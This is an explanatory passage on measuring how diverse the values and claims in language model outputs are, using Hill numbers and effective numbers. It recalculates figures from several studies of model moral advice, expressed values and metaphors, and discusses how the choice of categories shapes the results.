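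At q = 1 the Hill number is the geometric mean of the rarities, 2.80, and at q = 2 it is the harmonic mean, 2.63. The harmonic mean is closer to the small rarities, which belong to the common categories. As q grows without limit, only the most common category counts, and the Hill number approaches one divided by the largest share, which is 2 on the streets question.

An order-2 number of 2.63 also means that if users of the model compared their answers in random pairs, it would take 2.63 pairs on average to find one in which both users had received the same position. Political scientists use Hill numbers to count the effective number of parties in a parliament, and economists use their reciprocals to measure how far a few companies dominate an industry.

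### The replication principle

Jost's case for effective numbers rests on the replication principle, which is that pooling two equally large and equally diverse sets with nothing in common should double the diversity. Suppose a model answers the streets question a hundred times and its answers split 50/30/20 over three positions. It then answers a question about school uniforms a hundred times, with the same split over three unrelated positions. The pooled two hundred answers contain six positions, two with a share of 0.25, two with 0.15 and two with 0.10, and should be twice as diverse as either set alone.

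The raw indices fail this test. The Gini-Simpson index rises from 0.62 to 0.81 (31%), and the entropy from 1.03 to 1.72 (67%). The corresponding effective numbers double, from 2.63 to 5.26 and from 2.80 to 5.60, as does every other Hill number. Pooling halves each share and doubles the number of terms, so it multiplies Σp^q by 2 × (½)^q, which is 2^(1−q). Raising that to the power 1/(1−q) gives 2, whatever the shares were. By the same arithmetic, a researcher who splits every category into two equal parts doubles the effective number without collecting any new answers.

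Biologists had long reasoned as though their indices obeyed the principle. They measured the similarity of communities by dividing the average index of the individual communities by the index of the pooled communities. Jost applies this method to two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia. Each has 50 equally common species, and they share none. Each community holds half of the total diversity, so the ratio should be 0.5. It is 0.5 with richness, but 0.85 with Shannon entropy and 0.99 with the Gini-Simpson index, although a ratio of 1 is supposed to mean that the communities are identical. After conversion to effective numbers, the ratio is 0.5 for all three.

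Leinster adapts another of Jost's examples, in which an oil company plans work that will destroy all life on 8 of 16 equal islands. Each island has four equally common species found nowhere else. The company's lawyer says the work will preserve 83% of the diversity, because entropy will fall from ln 64 to ln 32. The environmentalists' lawyer says it will destroy 83%, because those 8 islands have an entropy of ln 32 out of a total of ln 64. Both divisions are correct, but in effective numbers the islands go from 64 species to 32, so half the diversity is lost.

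If an update removed half of a model's 64 equally common values, the developer could use a standard index to report that the model had kept 83% of its value diversity.

A theorem gives the principle further support. Leinster, in *Measuring diversity*, a set of lecture slides, lists six properties that a diversity measure should have:

- The order in which the categories are listed makes no difference.
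- Adding a category with a share of zero makes no difference.
- Small changes in the shares of the categories present cause only small changes in diversity.
- A single category has a diversity of 1.
- The replication principle holds.
- If two sets have no categories in common and one of them becomes more diverse without changing size, the diversity of the two together does not fall.

The Hill numbers are the only measures with all six properties. The theorem doesn't determine which order to use, and it applies only to measures that ignore how similar the categories are.

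One can doubt that measured diversity should always double when the number of equally common values doubles. For someone who will read three answers from a model, the difference between 50 equally common values and 100 hardly matters, and the Gini-Simpson index rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. Jost accepts raw indices for specific purposes like this one. The replication principle matters when people say that one model is twice as diverse as another, or that training removed a third of a model's diversity.

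### Diversity profiles

Plotting the Hill number against q gives a curve called a diversity profile. The curve never rises, because a higher q gives rare categories less weight. It is flat if all the categories present are equally common, and it falls more steeply the more a few of them dominate. Jost describes a community with a richness of 100, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.967. Those values are hard to relate to one another, but as Hill numbers they are 100, 50 and 30, which makes it easy to see that a few species dominate.

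If one source's profile lies above another's at every order, the first source is more diverse however much weight rare categories get. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies Hill numbers to image models, illustrates this with two forests. One has the same diversity at every order, while the other starts lower and falls further as the order rises and evenness counts for more.

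Profiles can also cross, as they do for the two models that richness and the Gini-Simpson index ranked in opposite orders.

| Order q | One of 0.5, ten of 0.05 | Five of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.32 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 5 |
| No upper limit | 2 | 5 |

The curves cross at about q = 1.36. The first model is more diverse below that order, and the second is more diverse above it. The ranking depends on q because the models differ in both how many positions they express and how far one position dominates, and q determines how much weight each difference gets.

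Profiles often cross in real data. Leinster looked at published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. A researcher who reports a single order for data like these may have picked the one that favors a preferred conclusion, knowingly or not. Leinster recommends using all the Hill numbers. Leinster and Cobbold's paper *Measuring diversity* likewise recommends comparing whole profiles instead of single statistics. Their formula also accounts for how similar the species are.

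A profile determines all the shares but not which category each one belongs to, so like any other spread score, it can't replace a match score.

### Moral advice from models and from Reddit

A study of moral advice shows what the conversion can add to published results. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 22,451 posts and their replies from the second half of 2024, from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. To make models less likely to answer from memorized discussions, they had GPT-4o mini retell each post in neutral language. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 1,618 posts (7.2%) that it never recognized. These dilemmas have 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. Each judgment consists of a verdict,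 acceptable or unacceptable, and a written reason.

They put each dilemma to ten language models, including GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models that are now several generations old. Each model answered each dilemma as many times as people had. When people largely agreed on the verdict, so did the models. When people were split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average. The models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

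To study the reasons, Russo and colleagues ran a classifier over both sets of texts and extracted 3,783 different value expressions. Many, such as "emotional well-being of your brother", were too specific to count. An algorithm grouped the expressions into 73 clusters by their embeddings, and five annotators then merged and corrected the clusters until 60 values remained. The algorithm's clusters were not well separated, so the number 60 depends a good deal on the annotators' judgment.

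Nine of the ten most common values are the same for people and models, and autonomy comes first for both. But autonomy makes up 22.3% of the models' value mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. The models' top ten values make up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Russo and colleagues also calculated a normalized entropy for each dilemma, which averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. The difference was largest for the dilemmas on which people disagreed most.

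Dynamic Moral Profiling is a prompting method designed to narrow the gap. For each topic, such as family or work, it randomly draws a share for each of the 60 values, centered on how often people in the whole dataset mention that value. For each answer, it then samples a small profile from those shares, such as three values with weights that add up to 1. The prompt includes this profile and an instruction to base the judgment entirely on it. Because each answer gets a new profile, the answers should vary roughly as people's do.

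The average difference between the models' and people's verdicts fell to 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best earlier method, which pooled several models' answers. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and normalized entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological framework, brought no improvement.

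The improvement in verdicts is the more convincing result, since the profiles contain values but no verdicts. The greater diversity of values is partly a product of the method, because the prompt includes values in roughly the proportions people use, and the score then counts the values in the model's reasons.

The comparison between people and models also has limits. The forum's users are a self-selected group and wrote freely, whereas the basic prompt asked the models for a concise explanation from "an impartial moral evaluator". A neutral judge may well invoke fewer values than a group of commenters. Still, the difference between 81.6% and 35.2% is probably too large to come from the prompt's wording alone.

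### What normalized entropy measures

Normalized entropy divides Shannon entropy by the largest value it could have. With k categories that is ln k, so

J = H / ln k

The result runs from 0, when one category accounts for everything, to 1, when all k categories are equally common. It measures evenness, meaning how close the shares are to equal, and gives little information about the number of categories. A set of five equally common values scores 1, as does a set of fifty.

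Normalized entropy also depends on the length of the category list. On the streets question, the entropy of 1.03 divided by ln 3 gives 0.94. If the list had contained ten possible positions, seven of which never occurred, the same answers would give 1.03/ln 10, or 0.45. The effective number is 2.80 in both cases.

Counting only the categories that occur avoids the unused entries, but the score can then fall when a model adds new values to those it already expresses. Suppose a model splits its mentions evenly between two values, which gives a normalized entropy of 1. It then starts to mention eight more values, each 1% of the time, and the first two drop to 46% each. Normalized entropy falls to 0.47, while the order-1 effective number rises from 2 to 2.95.

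If k is known, normalized entropy converts directly. Since H = J ln k, the effective number e^H is k^J. Russo and colleagues do not state what they divided by, but ln 60 is the natural assumption, because they used the same 60 values throughout. On that assumption, the published averages convert as follows:

- Models: 60^0.46 = 6.6 effective values
- People: 60^0.57 = 10.3 effective values
- Models with Dynamic Moral Profiling: 60^0.52 = 8.4 effective values

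These effective numbers are calculated from the study's published figures, since the study does not report any. Each is the geometric mean of the effective numbers for the individual dilemmas, because the study averaged normalized entropies over dilemmas. All three are likely to be somewhat too low, because there were about 32 judgments per dilemma and small samples miss rare values.

The conversion makes the gap look wider. A normalized entropy of 0.57 is 24% higher than one of 0.46, but 10.3 effective values are 57% more than 6.6. The benefit of the prompting method also grows. Russo and colleagues report that it increased value diversity by 13.1%, which matches the ratio of the two entropies, 0.52/0.46, but the increase in effective numbers is 28%. Jost warned against treating a ratio of entropies as a ratio of diversities, and doing so here led the researchers to understate their method's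 benefit.

These conversions assume that each entropy was divided by ln 60. If each was instead divided by the logarithm of the number of values that occurred in that dilemma, the scores for people and models would have different denominators and couldn't be converted without the underlying counts. For example, if people mentioned 40 of the values in a typical dilemma and models mentioned 15, the same scores would correspond to about 8.2 effective values for people and 3.5 for models. A study that reports normalized entropy should therefore also report k, or simply give the effective number.

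### Recalculating the gap for all dilemmas together

A second calculation uses the published shares for all the dilemmas pooled. It needs no assumption about the normalizer, but it gives ranges instead of exact numbers because the study published only the ten largest shares on each side.

The models' ten largest shares, in percent, are 22.3, 12.7, 10.9, 7.8, 6.6, 5.9, 4.7, 3.9, 3.6 and 3.2. The other 50 values make up the remaining 18.4%, and none of them can have more than 3.2%, or it would be in the top ten. Diversity is highest if the 18.4% is spread evenly over all 50 values, at 0.368% each. Diversity is lowest if the 18.4% is concentrated in as few values as possible, with five at 3.2% and one at 2.4%.

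At order 2, the squares of the ten known shares add up to 0.0977. The remaining values add 0.0007 if they are spread evenly and 0.0057 if they are concentrated. The effective number is therefore between 9.7 (1/0.1034) and 10.2 (1/0.0984). At order 1, the ten known shares contribute 1.884 to the entropy, and the rest contribute between 0.640 and 1.031. The total entropy is between 2.524 and 2.915, so the effective number is between 12.5 (*e*^2.524) and 18.4 (*e*^2.915).

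For people, the ten largest shares are 5.5%, 4.5%, 4.2%, 3.9%, 3.8%, 3.5%, 3.3%, 2.2%, 2.2% and 2.1%. The remaining 64.8% is spread over at most 50 values, each with no more than 2.1%. At order 2, the squares of the ten known shares add up to 0.0135, and the squares of the remaining shares add between 0.0084 and 0.0136. At order 1, the known shares contribute 1.162 to the entropy, and the remaining shares contribute between 2.506 and 2.816.

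| Order q | Effective values, models | Effective values, people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 60 | 41 to 60 |
| 1 | 12.5 to 18.4 | 39.2 to 53.4 |
| 2 | 9.7 to 10.2 | 37.0 to 45.7 |
| No upper limit | 4.5 | 18.2 |

At order 1, people express at least twice and possibly four times as many effective values as the models. At order 2, the ratio is between 3.6 and 4.7. The ranges are narrower at order 2 because the unpublished shares are small, and squaring them reduces them to almost nothing. When only the most common value counts, the effective number can be calculated exactly as one divided by autonomy's share.

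At order 0, there may be no gap between models and people. Russo and colleagues describe the values that people mention less often as nearly absent from the models' reasons, but a nearly absent value still counts in full toward richness. If both the models and the people mentioned each of the 60 values at least once, richness would be 60 for both, and a researcher who reported only richness could conclude that they express equally diverse values. The gap can close only if q is quite close to 0, though. Even at q = 0.5, the same method gives at most 33 effective values for the models and at least 40 for people.

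The pooled numbers are much larger than the 6.6 and 10.3 for single dilemmas because different dilemmas call for different values, as a quarrel about a wedding and a quarrel about a work shift do. The single-dilemma figures are more relevant to someone asking for advice, who has only one dilemma. The pooled figures describe the moral vocabulary that models use across the whole collection, and the gap is considerably wider in these figures.

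### Whether any diversity is the "true" one

Jost (2006) called the converted numbers "true diversities". Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008), in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, objected that the name is misleading. The recalculation gives a good reason to be wary of it. The models' pooled answers have an effective number of about 10 at order 2, more than 12 at order 1 and perhaps as many as 60 at order 0. All of these are correct Hill numbers for the same answers, and it is hard to see why only one of them would be the true diversity.

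Jost singled out order q = 1, at which every species counts in proportion to its frequency. Hill numbers of lower order give disproportionate weight to rare species, and those of higher order to common ones. Jost argues that this proportional weighting, rather than fashion, explains why the exponential of entropy appears in so many sciences. Wright and colleagues used order 1 for the factual claims of language models for a similar reason, that it balances frequent and rare claims.

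That makes order 1 a sensible default, but weighting values by their frequency is contestable. Someone who thinks a minority's moral view deserves a hearing however few people hold it has reason to prefer a lower order, while a higher order may suit someone who wants to know what most users will encounter. No property of the formula can settle how much rare views should matter.

In 2019 Jost made the more modest claim that the effective number of species best captures the concept of diversity most biologists actually use. Jost added that it is certainly not perfect, since it treats all species as equally different. Ecologists have largely accepted this claim. Estève and de Marneffe describe how a growing consensus around Hill numbers emerged from this and other disputes about the properties a diversity measure should have.

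Researchers usually deal with the problem of choosing q by publishing the whole profile. This prevents them from hiding the result at an inconvenient order, and it lets readers with different priorities look up the number they care about. But the profile only shows how the result depends on q. A company choosing between two models whose profiles cross still has to decide how much a rarely expressed value should count, and so does a researcher who trains a model to raise its score.

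## Deciding which statements express the same value

A researcher has to choose the categories before calculating Hill numbers, and it is often unclear whether two statements express the same value. The fifty answers that favor broad expansion of car-free streets might include twenty-five that want cleaner air and twenty-five that want children to be safe. A researcher counting policies would put all fifty in one category, but one counting values would probably use two, since clean air and child safety are different values.

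### How splitting a category changes the number

Suppose a researcher divides a category with share *p* into *k* equal parts. Each part has a share of p/k, so *k* new terms replace the old term −p ln p in the entropy formula:

−k × (p/k) ln(p/k) = −p ln p + p ln k

The split raises the entropy H by p ln k. The order-1 effective number is e^H, so the split multiplies it by e^(p ln k), or k^p.

Splitting the largest category on the streets question in half multiplies the effective number by 2^0.5, or 1.41, and raises it from 2.80 to 3.96. Merging broad expansion and expansion with exemptions into one position makes the shares 80/20 and lowers the effective number to 1.65. Changing the order from 0 to 2 with the original three categories lowers the number only from 3 to 2.63, so for these hundred answers the choice of categories matters much more than the choice of order.

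Because the share is the exponent, splitting a common category has a larger effect than splitting a rare one. Splitting the category with a share of 0.2 in half raises the order-1 number only to 3.22. The difference is larger at order 2, where the number is 3.92 after splitting the largest category and 2.78 after splitting the smallest. Richness rises from 3 to 4 either way. An unequal split also has a smaller effect than an equal one. If 45 of the fifty answers cite cleaner air and five cite safety for children, the split multiplies the order-1 number by 1.18 instead of 1.41.

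Splitting can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model expresses the same three positions in shares of 20/40/40. Its effective number is 2.87, slightly above the first model's 2.80. If the researcher divides broad expansion into two equal parts for both models, the second model's effective number rises to 3.30 and the first's to 3.96. The first model gains more because it expresses the divided position more often. A researcher can therefore favor a model, even by accident, by dividing the positions it expresses most often into finer categories.

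### The 97% rule in microbiology

Microbiologists have faced this problem for decades, because nobody can sort most bacteria into species by looking at them. They usually read the sequence of one gene that all bacteria carry, called 16S rRNA, and use each group of sequences that match at 97% or more of their positions as a stand-in for a species. This threshold roughly matched the boundary between named species and kept small reading errors from being counted as new species. Software can now correct most of those errors, so many microbiologists count every exact variant of the gene instead.

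Fasolo, Deb and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches on the same data in *ASV vs OTUs clustering*. They took 34 samples along 700 meters of Italian coast, from farmland to the seashore, and found 13,073 exact variants. They then clustered the variants at 99% and 97% similarity. The table gives each result as a percentage of the result for exact variants.

| Measure | 99% clusters | 97% clusters |
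|---|---|---|
| Richness | 95.7% | 83.6% |
| Shannon entropy | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| Gini-Simpson index | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Share of the most common category | 119.3% | 183.3% |

The small changes in entropy and the Gini-Simpson index are misleading, for the reasons Jost gave. Fasolo and colleagues also report evenness, defined as e^H divided by richness, which fell to 76.3% at 97%. Multiplying 0.763 by 0.836, the corresponding figure for richness, gives 0.64, so the order-1 effective number fell by roughly a third.

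For other genes there is no customary threshold. Cholet, Lisik and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological Observations Based on Functional Gene Sequencing*, studied genes involved in the nitrogen cycle on a French mudflat. One gene had 569 exact variants, which became 111 categories at a threshold of 97%, 50 at 95%, 15 at 90% and 6 at 85%. For another gene, the mudflat's ridges had higher richness, entropy and Gini-Simpson index than its troughs when they counted 97% clusters, but lower values of all three when they counted exact variants. The threshold may not be the only cause of this reversal, since the clustering procedure also discarded many more of the raw sequences.

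Such reversals seem to be the exception. *A heritability-based comparison of methods used to cluster 16S rRNA gene sequences* (2016) found that the absolute diversity of a sample differed significantly between almost all clustering methods, but that the methods ranked samples similarly by entropy and by the Gini-Simpson index. The average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. A microbiologist can therefore compare samples within one study with some confidence, but should not compare one study's species count with another's.

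Even a shared threshold doesn't make counts comparable. In *Microbial Community Composition and Diversity via 16S rRNA Gene Amplicons* (2015), three algorithms with the equivalent of a 97% threshold sorted the same sequences into 12,942, 14,107 and 189,391 categories. After non-bacterial sequences were removed and the number of sequences per sample was equalized, the average counts were much closer but still ranged from 605 to 1,235.

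There may be no correct threshold. Hackmann (2025), in *Setting new boundaries of 16S rRNA gene identity for prokaryotic taxonomy*, compared sequences from 19,556 strains. In 90% of cases, the least similar sequences within a species matched at 97.2% to 100% of positions, and those within a genus at 90.1% to 99.0%. The ranges overlap, so two sequences that match at 98% could come from one species or from two. Some errors consistently inflate the species count. *The Variability of the 16S rRNA Gene in Bacterial Genomes* (2013) found 14 genomes that each contain copies of the gene less than 97% alike, so a 97% threshold can count a single bacterium as two species. Counting exact variants inflates the count further. *16S rRNA phylogeny and clustering is not a reliable proxy* (2024) counted 14,239 variants in the genus *Streptomyces*, which has about 650 recognized species.

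Researchers who study values have a harder task than microbiologists, who can check their clusters against species described from other evidence and who agree on how to measure the similarity of two sequences. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how far "fairness" is from "equality".

### Where the categories come from

Survey options are the simplest categories because the questionnaire's writers have already defined them. The model can't add a category, so the effective number can't exceed the number of options. Researchers can still change the result by merging options afterward. If a model's answers on a five-point agreement scale split 10/30/20/30/10, the order-1 effective number is 4.50. Merging the two agree options and the two disagree options gives 40/20/40, which lowers the number to 2.87.

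Researchers can sort free text into a fixed list of values, but they can then count no more values than the list contains. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list has 10 to 19 values, depending on the version, and Milton Rokeach's has 36. Russo and colleagues drew their list of 60 from the moral advice they studied. A list designed for people may leave out much of what a model expresses. Huang and colleagues found equivalents in Claude's conversations for all of Schwartz's and Rokeach's values, but few of the human lists they examined covered values such as "logical coherence", which are common in an assistant's work.

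Clustering embeddings avoids a ready-made list, but the researcher still controls the number of categories. The widely used *k*-means method requires the number in advance. Density-based methods group statements that lie in crowded regions of the embedding space, and the number of clusters depends on how crowded or large the researcher requires a region to be to count as a cluster.

Some researchers combine clustering with human judgment. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked language models for solutions to climate change and had another model extract 95,568 different keywords from the answers. They clustered the embeddings of 12,000 keywords, corrected and named the clusters by hand, and used an algorithm to assign each remaining keyword to the topic of its nearest neighbors. This gave 48 topics, and a manual check found 89% of the assignments correct. The check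 did not test whether the keywords should be divided into 48 topics rather than 20 or 200.

Mutual entailment is a stricter test. It groups two statements only if each follows from the other. "The city should ban cars downtown" is grouped with "Cars should be banned from the city's downtown", but not with "The city should ban cars downtown on Sundays", which follows from the first statement but doesn't imply it.

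Finally, a language model can read each answer and name the value in its own words. This method can find values nobody anticipated, but it also tends to produce near-synonyms, which someone then has to merge.

### One set of conversations at four levels

*Values in the Wild* shows how much the number of distinct values depends on the level of detail. Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and name the values in the assistant's replies, using one to four words for each. They grouped the resulting 3,307 values into 266 clusters, those into 26, and those into 5. They chose four levels with five categories at the top, and used a formula to set the approximate sizes of the levels in between.

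The five top-level categories and their shares of all value mentions are practical (31.4%), epistemic (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). Epistemic values, such as accuracy and intellectual honesty, concern knowledge. The order-1 effective number for these shares is 4.7, close to the maximum of 5. Someone who saw only this level might conclude that Claude's values are almost evenly balanced.

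At the bottom level, five values out of 3,307 account for nearly 24% of the mentions. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the order-2 effective number. Claude expressed an average of 4.0 values per conversation, so "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, makes up about 5.9% of mentions. Converting the ten most common values this way gives about 80 effective values if the remaining mentions are spread evenly over the other values, and about 45 if they are as concentrated as possible. For the same conversations, the order-2 number at the top level is 4.4.

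Neither end of the hierarchy is clearly right. The bottom level separates "patient autonomy" from "team autonomy", which seems sensible because a patient's right to refuse treatment has little to do with how a manager runs a team. It also separates "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision", which look like three names for one value. A middle level would merge some of these near-synonyms but could lose useful distinctions.

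Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and found the extracted values acceptable in 98.8% of cases. This doesn't establish which statements express the same value, because the reviewers judged whether the labels fitted the conversation, and several different sets of labels could have fitted equally well. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether two reviewers would agree. They warn that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in another Claude model's replies.

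### Refusals, neutral answers and lists

Some answers, such as refusals, don't fit any position. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out, which is reasonable for comparing a model's opinions with people's. Suppose a model refuses to answer the streets question 20 times out of a hundred and otherwise keeps its 50/30/20 split. The effective number stays at 2.80 if the researcher drops the refusals, but rises to 3.76 if refusing counts as a fourth category. The model then looks more diverse because it has become less willing to answer. Reporting the refusal rate separately avoids this problem.

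A refusal can express values even when it states no position. Claude's refusals in *Values in the Wild* often expressed "harm prevention" or "ethical boundaries", so dropping them would remove evidence about expressed values. Neutral answers can also express values. In one test conversation, a user pressed an assistant to say that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant described both sides of the debate among scholars and declined to choose. Its replies were labeled "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". A survey would probably have recorded the same replies as no opinion.

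The results also depend on how clearly a value must be expressed to be counted. In another test conversation, an assistant shortened product titles for a website. The main labeling method found four values in its replies, including "helpfulness" and "efficiency". A stricter version, which counted only values that the assistant stated explicitly, found none.

Researchers must decide how to weight answers that list several views. Suppose ninety answers favor broad expansion of car-free streets and ten lay out all three positions. Counting every position in every answer gives 100 mentions of broad expansion and 10 of each of the others, for an order-1 effective number of 1.76. If each answer instead has a total weight of 1, split equally among the positions it lists, the effective number is 1.34. If the lists are left out, it is 1. Counting every mention is useful for measuring the range of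 views users see, while leaving out the lists is useful for measuring which position the model takes when it takes one.

### Seventy million claims

Wright and colleagues used mutual entailment to sort factual claims made by 27 language models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families and were released between late 2022 and August 2025. They generated 1.7 million responses on topics such as democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. Llama 3.1 70B then split the responses into claims, three sentences at a time.

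A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, sorted the claims into clusters. Comparing every pair among 70 million claims would have taken far too long, so the model checked each claim only against the clusters containing the six earlier claims with the most similar embeddings. In a trial that looked at the ten nearest claims, 98.4% of the matches were among the nearest six.

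A claim needs to match only one member of a cluster to join it, so a chain of small differences can connect claims that wouldn't match directly. Wright and colleagues therefore used embeddings to break up any cluster with more than 100 claims. Large clusters have the greatest influence on the effective number, so the result still depends partly on embeddings.

Diversity was measured as the order-1 effective number of claims per topic. In every family except Qwen, diversity tended to rise from one generation to the next. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains, and GPT-5 expressed more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o.

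Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. The estimate for medium-sized models was about 910 effective claims per topic. Small models, mostly those with up to 8 billion parameters, expressed about 219 more, and models with at least 27 billion parameters expressed about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more, which narrows the range of words they are likely to produce. Giving models web pages to draw on raised diversity by about 657 effective claims.

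An ordinary web search produced more diverse claims than any model. The top 40 Google results for each topic contained an average of 3,110 effective claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples were less complete than the models' and so missed more of the rare claims.

More diverse claims can still come mostly from one part of the world. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and didn't reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any of them.

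A strict rule for equivalence may explain part of the rise over time. If newer models write more detailed sentences, fewer of those sentences will be exactly equivalent, and the number of categories will grow even if the models make the same basic points. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores partial overlap between claims, but they don't test how much ignoring this overlap affects the trend.

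### Checking the clusters

To see what the entailment test added, Wright and colleagues also clustered the same claims by their embeddings alone. A language model then scored samples from both sets of clusters from 1 to 5 for cohesion, the extent to which the claims in a cluster share at least one piece of information. It also judged whether claims left outside any cluster belonged in one.

| Method | Cohesion | Missed members |
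|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | 4.17 | 13.8% |
| Embeddings alone | 3.48 | 0.4% |

Mutual entailment separates claims that belong together, which raises the effective number, while embeddings group different claims together, which lowers it. Wright and colleagues didn't tune the embedding method, so it might do better with other settings. The cohesion scores are also uncertain, because two human annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.44.

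For research on values, merging claims that disagree is a more serious error than separating claims that agree. A method that puts supporters and opponents of a policy in one category can't measure disagreement about it, even if it rarely separates claims that agree. Embeddings can place a contradiction closer to the original claim than a claim about a different subject. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the same sentence with "not" added, but 0.805 with the version that replaces "information theory" with "quantum theory".

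Many researchers skip categories and report the average similarity between the embeddings of whole responses. When Wright and colleagues did this with the same responses, most of the pattern disappeared. Similarity changed little over time except for Gemma 1 and GPT-5, and neither model size nor access to web pages had a visible effect. Average similarity fell by 0.2 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but that number has no obvious meaning, unlike a fivefold increase in effective claims.

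Web search was more diverse than the models on both measures, so that finding doesn't depend on how the claims were sorted. The rise in diversity over time is less certain, because it is clear only when claims are the unit of analysis. Average similarity may be too crude to detect it, as Wright and colleagues argue, or their categories may be too narrow. Repeating the analysis with a looser rule for equivalence would help tell these explanations apart.

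### How many metaphors for time?

Counts can differ widely even for much simpler material, as a dispute about metaphors shows. In the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models are converging on the same few ideas. In their leading example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the researchers saw "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

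Schaeffer and colleagues tested this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They collected 50 metaphors from each of 15 mostly newer models on each of twelve topics, including time, love and food. A two-dimensional plot of these answers keeps only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so groups that look merged on the plot may be separate in the full space. They therefore clustered embeddings with many more dimensions, using three methods:

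- A mixture model, which treats the answers as coming from several overlapping groups, found 22 to 41 clusters per topic.
- A density-based method found 6 to 17.
- A graph-based method, which links each answer to its nearest neighbors, suggested 4 to 23.

None of the methods found only two clusters at the main settings, but the number of clusters varied widely between methods. With the density-based method, raising the minimum cluster size from 5 answers to 50 lowered the typical count from 32.5 to 4.

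Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalyzed 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. In samples of 750 metaphors, to match the size of the new data, the density-based method found only 2 or 3 clusters and the graph-based method found 1 to 3. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the low counts to embeddings that lie closer together in the older data. But someone who had used only those two methods on a sample of that size could have reported two clusters in good faith, so the number of embedding clusters is weak evidence for either side.

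Reading the metaphors gives stronger evidence. Claude Fable 5 labeled what each of the 750 new answers compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several comparisons. In the older data, a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no second group of comparable size.

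The effective number of metaphors in the new data is 6.23 when calculated over all the comparisons. But 132 answers, all from 5 of the 15 models, offered the user several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the share that used a river rises to 85.1% and the effective number falls to 1.86. In the older data, leaving out one model that answered with long lists lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

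The effective numbers of 1.86 and 2.05 don't support the claim of two clusters, because a value near 2 can come from either two equally common metaphors or one very common metaphor and a few rare ones. Readers need each metaphor's share to distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to publish the shares along with the effective number.

Smaller decisions about categories also changed the count. Schaeffer and colleagues merged "scroll" into "book" but kept "river", "tide", "ocean" and "glacier" apart. Merging those four would lower the count from 6.23 to about 5.2. They also counted the 23 rarest comparisons as a single category with a share of 0.046. By the splitting formula, counting them separately would raise the count to at most about 7.2 (6.23 × 23^0.046). The river would remain dominant under any of these choices, so that conclusion is much safer than any exact count.

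Answers can be divided even more finely, because a river can illustrate different ideas about time. One answer may use it to say that no moment can be kept, and another that nobody can swim against the current. The labels for the new data distinguish 49 such points under "river", with an effective number of about 15. We would count the river once to study clichés, but count the points separately to study what the models say about time. The same choice arises with values. A model might appeal to freedom in a hundred answers, using the word for freedom from interference in some and for the means to live as one chooses in others.

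## Counting similar values as partly the same

If a model appeals to care in half of its answers and to compassion in the other half, its effective number of values is 2. A model that divides its answers equally between care and liberty also scores 2, although care is much closer to compassion than to liberty. Leinster and Cobbold describe the same problem in ecology, where six species of barnacle count as no less diverse than six very different species under the most common indices. Merging care and compassion would lower the first model's number to 1, but it would ignore any difference between them.

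A researcher can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by giving each pair of categories a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The table of these numbers is called a similarity matrix, usually written Z. Suppose that out of 100 statements, 40 appeal to care, 40 to compassion and 20 to liberty. The researcher judges the similarity between care and compassion to be 0.9, and between liberty and each of the other two to be 0.

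### Rao's quadratic entropy

In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao proposed measuring diversity as the average dissimilarity between two randomly drawn individuals, which here are statements. Dissimilarity is one minus similarity, so

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ (1 − Z(i, j))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of categories. The chance of drawing one care statement and one compassion statement is 2 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.32. Their dissimilarity is 0.1, so they contribute 0.032 to the sum. Care and liberty contribute 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.16, and so do compassion and liberty. Two statements from the same category contribute nothing. Rao's quadratic entropy Q is therefore 0.352, compared with a Gini-Simpson index of 0.64.

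If the similarity between every pair of different categories is 0, Q equals the Gini-Simpson index, and it has the same drawback of flattening out at high diversity.

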